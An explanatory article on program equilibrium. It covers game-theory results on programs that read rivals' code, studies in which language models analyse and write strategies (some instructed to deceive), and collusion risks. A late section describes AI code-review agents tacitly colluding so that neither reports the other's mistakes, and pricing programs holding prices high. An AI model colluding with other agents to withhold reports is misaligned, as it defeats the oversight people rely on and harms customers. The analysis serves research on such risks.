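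Checking code can also take a lot of computation. Critch and colleagues describe a search that tries every string in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^40 strings of length 20, and useful proofs are much longer than that. But a program that limits its search to very short proofs makes basic mistakes. If CUPOD only looks for proofs of up to ten characters, for example, it can't prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0.

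A better search would try likely proofs first. In the extreme case, two programs could each start with the proof that they cooperate with each other and finish in a fraction of a second. But the more the two programs may differ, the harder it is to know in advance which proof will work. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a practical version could run on an ordinary computer, and they expected that it could. Simulation takes time too, and Filan's tournament disqualified programs that ran for too long.

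A more basic doubt is whether a player runs the code it shows. Duclaux and colleagues studied the case where each player can always replace its program with one that makes any move it likes, without changing what the rival sees. They proved that the outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody picks a program at random are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game in which nobody picks a move at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. A player that can show one program and run another is in this position, so its published code gives the rival no reason to cooperate.

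An arena runs the programs itself and can pass the same files to the rivals, so it can easily guarantee that the code they read is the code that runs. A company that publishes its pricing code offers no such guarantee. Rivals could test the company's product, but Duclaux and colleagues note that a program may behave well on the inputs testers try and differently on all others.

Players may also prefer to keep their code secret, because in a zero-sum game a rival that knows their strategy can exploit it. Oesterheld gives this as the reason trading firms don't show each other their programs.

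### Language models as readers and authors

All of these programs are a few lines long and have a known design. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can judge less familiar code. They showed models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against a rival that always cooperates. They ran the strategies to get the right answers.

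The researchers also made the code harder to read. In one version they removed the comments and strategy names, and in another they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

| Model | Original code | Comments and strategy names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
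| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models clearly followed the logic of the code rather than just recognising the names of famous strategies. Step-by-step reasoning helped considerably. Models did worse on strategies that use random numbers.

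Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that agents that can tell whether a rival cooperates conditionally could use that ability to coordinate. But their test doesn't measure the ability, because it counts tit for tat, grim trigger and a program that always cooperates as cooperative. None of the three defects against an opponent that keeps cooperating, but a player deciding whether it can safely defect needs to know which one it is facing. Asking the models how each strategy responds to a defection would have tested whether they can tell the difference.

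In a second experiment, language models wrote the programs. All the agents used Kimi K2 but had different instructions. One type was told to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a third to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten rounds. In every round, each agent described a strategy in words and then wrote it in Python, and the two programs played ten moves.

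The agents played two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid where coins of their two colours appear. A player gains one point when it collects a coin of its own colour and loses two points when its opponent takes a coin of that colour. A cooperative player leaves the other's coins alone.

The instructions visibly affected the programs. GPT-4o classified each program by comparing it with the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's tricks and copied its ideas more than the other agents did. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to write misleading programs with any frequency. Payoff maximisers mixed attack and defence. GPT-4o's input also included the agents' descriptions of their own strategies, so its labels may partly reflect the strategies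 described rather than what the code did.

Deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents in either game, possibly because opponents could see a trick in the code by the next round and write a defence. All three types generally did best when paired with cooperative agents, though the other two types exploited those agents only moderately.

The programs made less use of each other's code than the set-up allowed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the programs' decisions depended most on the text of their rivals' code in the first round, and that this dependence then dropped sharply. The agents still reacted to each other, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous program. But the agents read the code between rounds, as in CodeClash's tournaments with visible code, and wrote programs that responded mainly to the opponent's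 moves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. A program that can retaliate within a ten-move match has little need to analyse its rival's code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense, where cooperation is worthwhile only if the programs read each other's code. Single-move matches would be a more direct test. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complex for most of the ten rounds. One deceptive agent's program simulated a greedy reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result.

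Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs in a replicator model. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle as either all cooperative or all deceptive, so deceivers could sustain themselves even though deception yielded low payoffs in individual matches.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these end points as approximate program equilibria, but the approximation is loose. In a program equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to any other program. Players in this model can switch only between three sets of instructions, and the researchers did not search for programs that would do better.

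### How much the programs need to know

Real competitors rarely see all of each other's code, but they often know something about it. Duclaux and colleagues studied how much knowledge cooperation requires. They used eight short programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and proved the outcome of almost every pairing. Two outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, so they ran their analysis under both possible answers.

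In this prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 points for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. When the programs can read each other completely, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate. In another, they always defect. In the third, they both cooperate 61% of the time and average 1.5 points each. Players choose the program DUPOC with a probability of at least one ninth in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and it is the only program that appears in all of them.

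Mutual defection remained possible, but evolving populations didn't end up there. In a replicator model, every random starting population reached full cooperation under one answer to the unsolved problem, and 95.9% did under the other. Most populations ended as a mixture of DUPOC and two programs that cooperate more readily, which earn the same as DUPOC as long as everyone cooperates. DUPOC is the hardest of the three to displace, because none of the eight programs earns more against DUPOC than DUPOC earns against itself.

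Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a probability for each of the eight rivals it might be facing. A program cooperated if the rivals it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, which measures its caution. The researchers define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the rival's identity that the available information removes. It runs from 0, when the information removes none of the uncertainty, to 1, when it identifies the rival exactly.

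Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs, which have a higher α, needed more information. The threshold was 0.14 with α = 0.5, while with α = 1 the programs had to identify their rival with certainty. In a few exceptions at low transparency, populations cycled between strategies without settling. Under the other answer to the unsolved problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

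These numbers come from eight programs that the researchers chose, none of which is a language model. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency generally makes more outcomes sustainable, because new information changes how programs act as well as what they can detect.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about cooperation that people don't want. Developers sometimes have AI agents check one another's work. Suppose two agents review each other's code, and each is rewarded for reporting the other's mistakes. If each is tempted to report, but both would prefer that neither reports than that both do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they cooperate, neither reports any mistakes, which harms the person relying on the reviews.

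Readable code could have a similar effect on prices. In the earlier market, two sellers can earn 300 each by charging 10, or compete the price down to 5 and earn 50 each. Suppose both submit a program that charges 10 if the other's program is identical and 5 otherwise. A seller that submits anything else faces a rival charging 5, so it can earn at most 50. The high price is therefore an equilibrium even if the market opens only once. Without readable code, sustaining that price requires a chance of at least 0.44 that the game continues.

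The number of sellers also matters less when they can read each other's code. With ten sellers, one that changes its program earns at most 10 instead of 60. Without readable code, ten sellers need about a 0.90 chance of another round to sustain cooperation. Customers pay for the sellers' gain, however many sellers there are.

Sellers whose programs compare source code would first have to settle on the same code, which would look much like an explicit agreement. Programs that prove or simulate what their rivals will do would not need identical code, so sellers could write them separately. The sellers would still have to be confident that the published programs were the ones setting the prices.

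Limiting what the programs learn about each other could help prevent such collusion, but hiding the source code may not be enough. In one version of their experiment, Duclaux and colleagues based the information only on how similar the programs' code was. With α = 0.5, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of just 0.07. Agents that know they run on the same model may likewise predict each other well without seeing any code.
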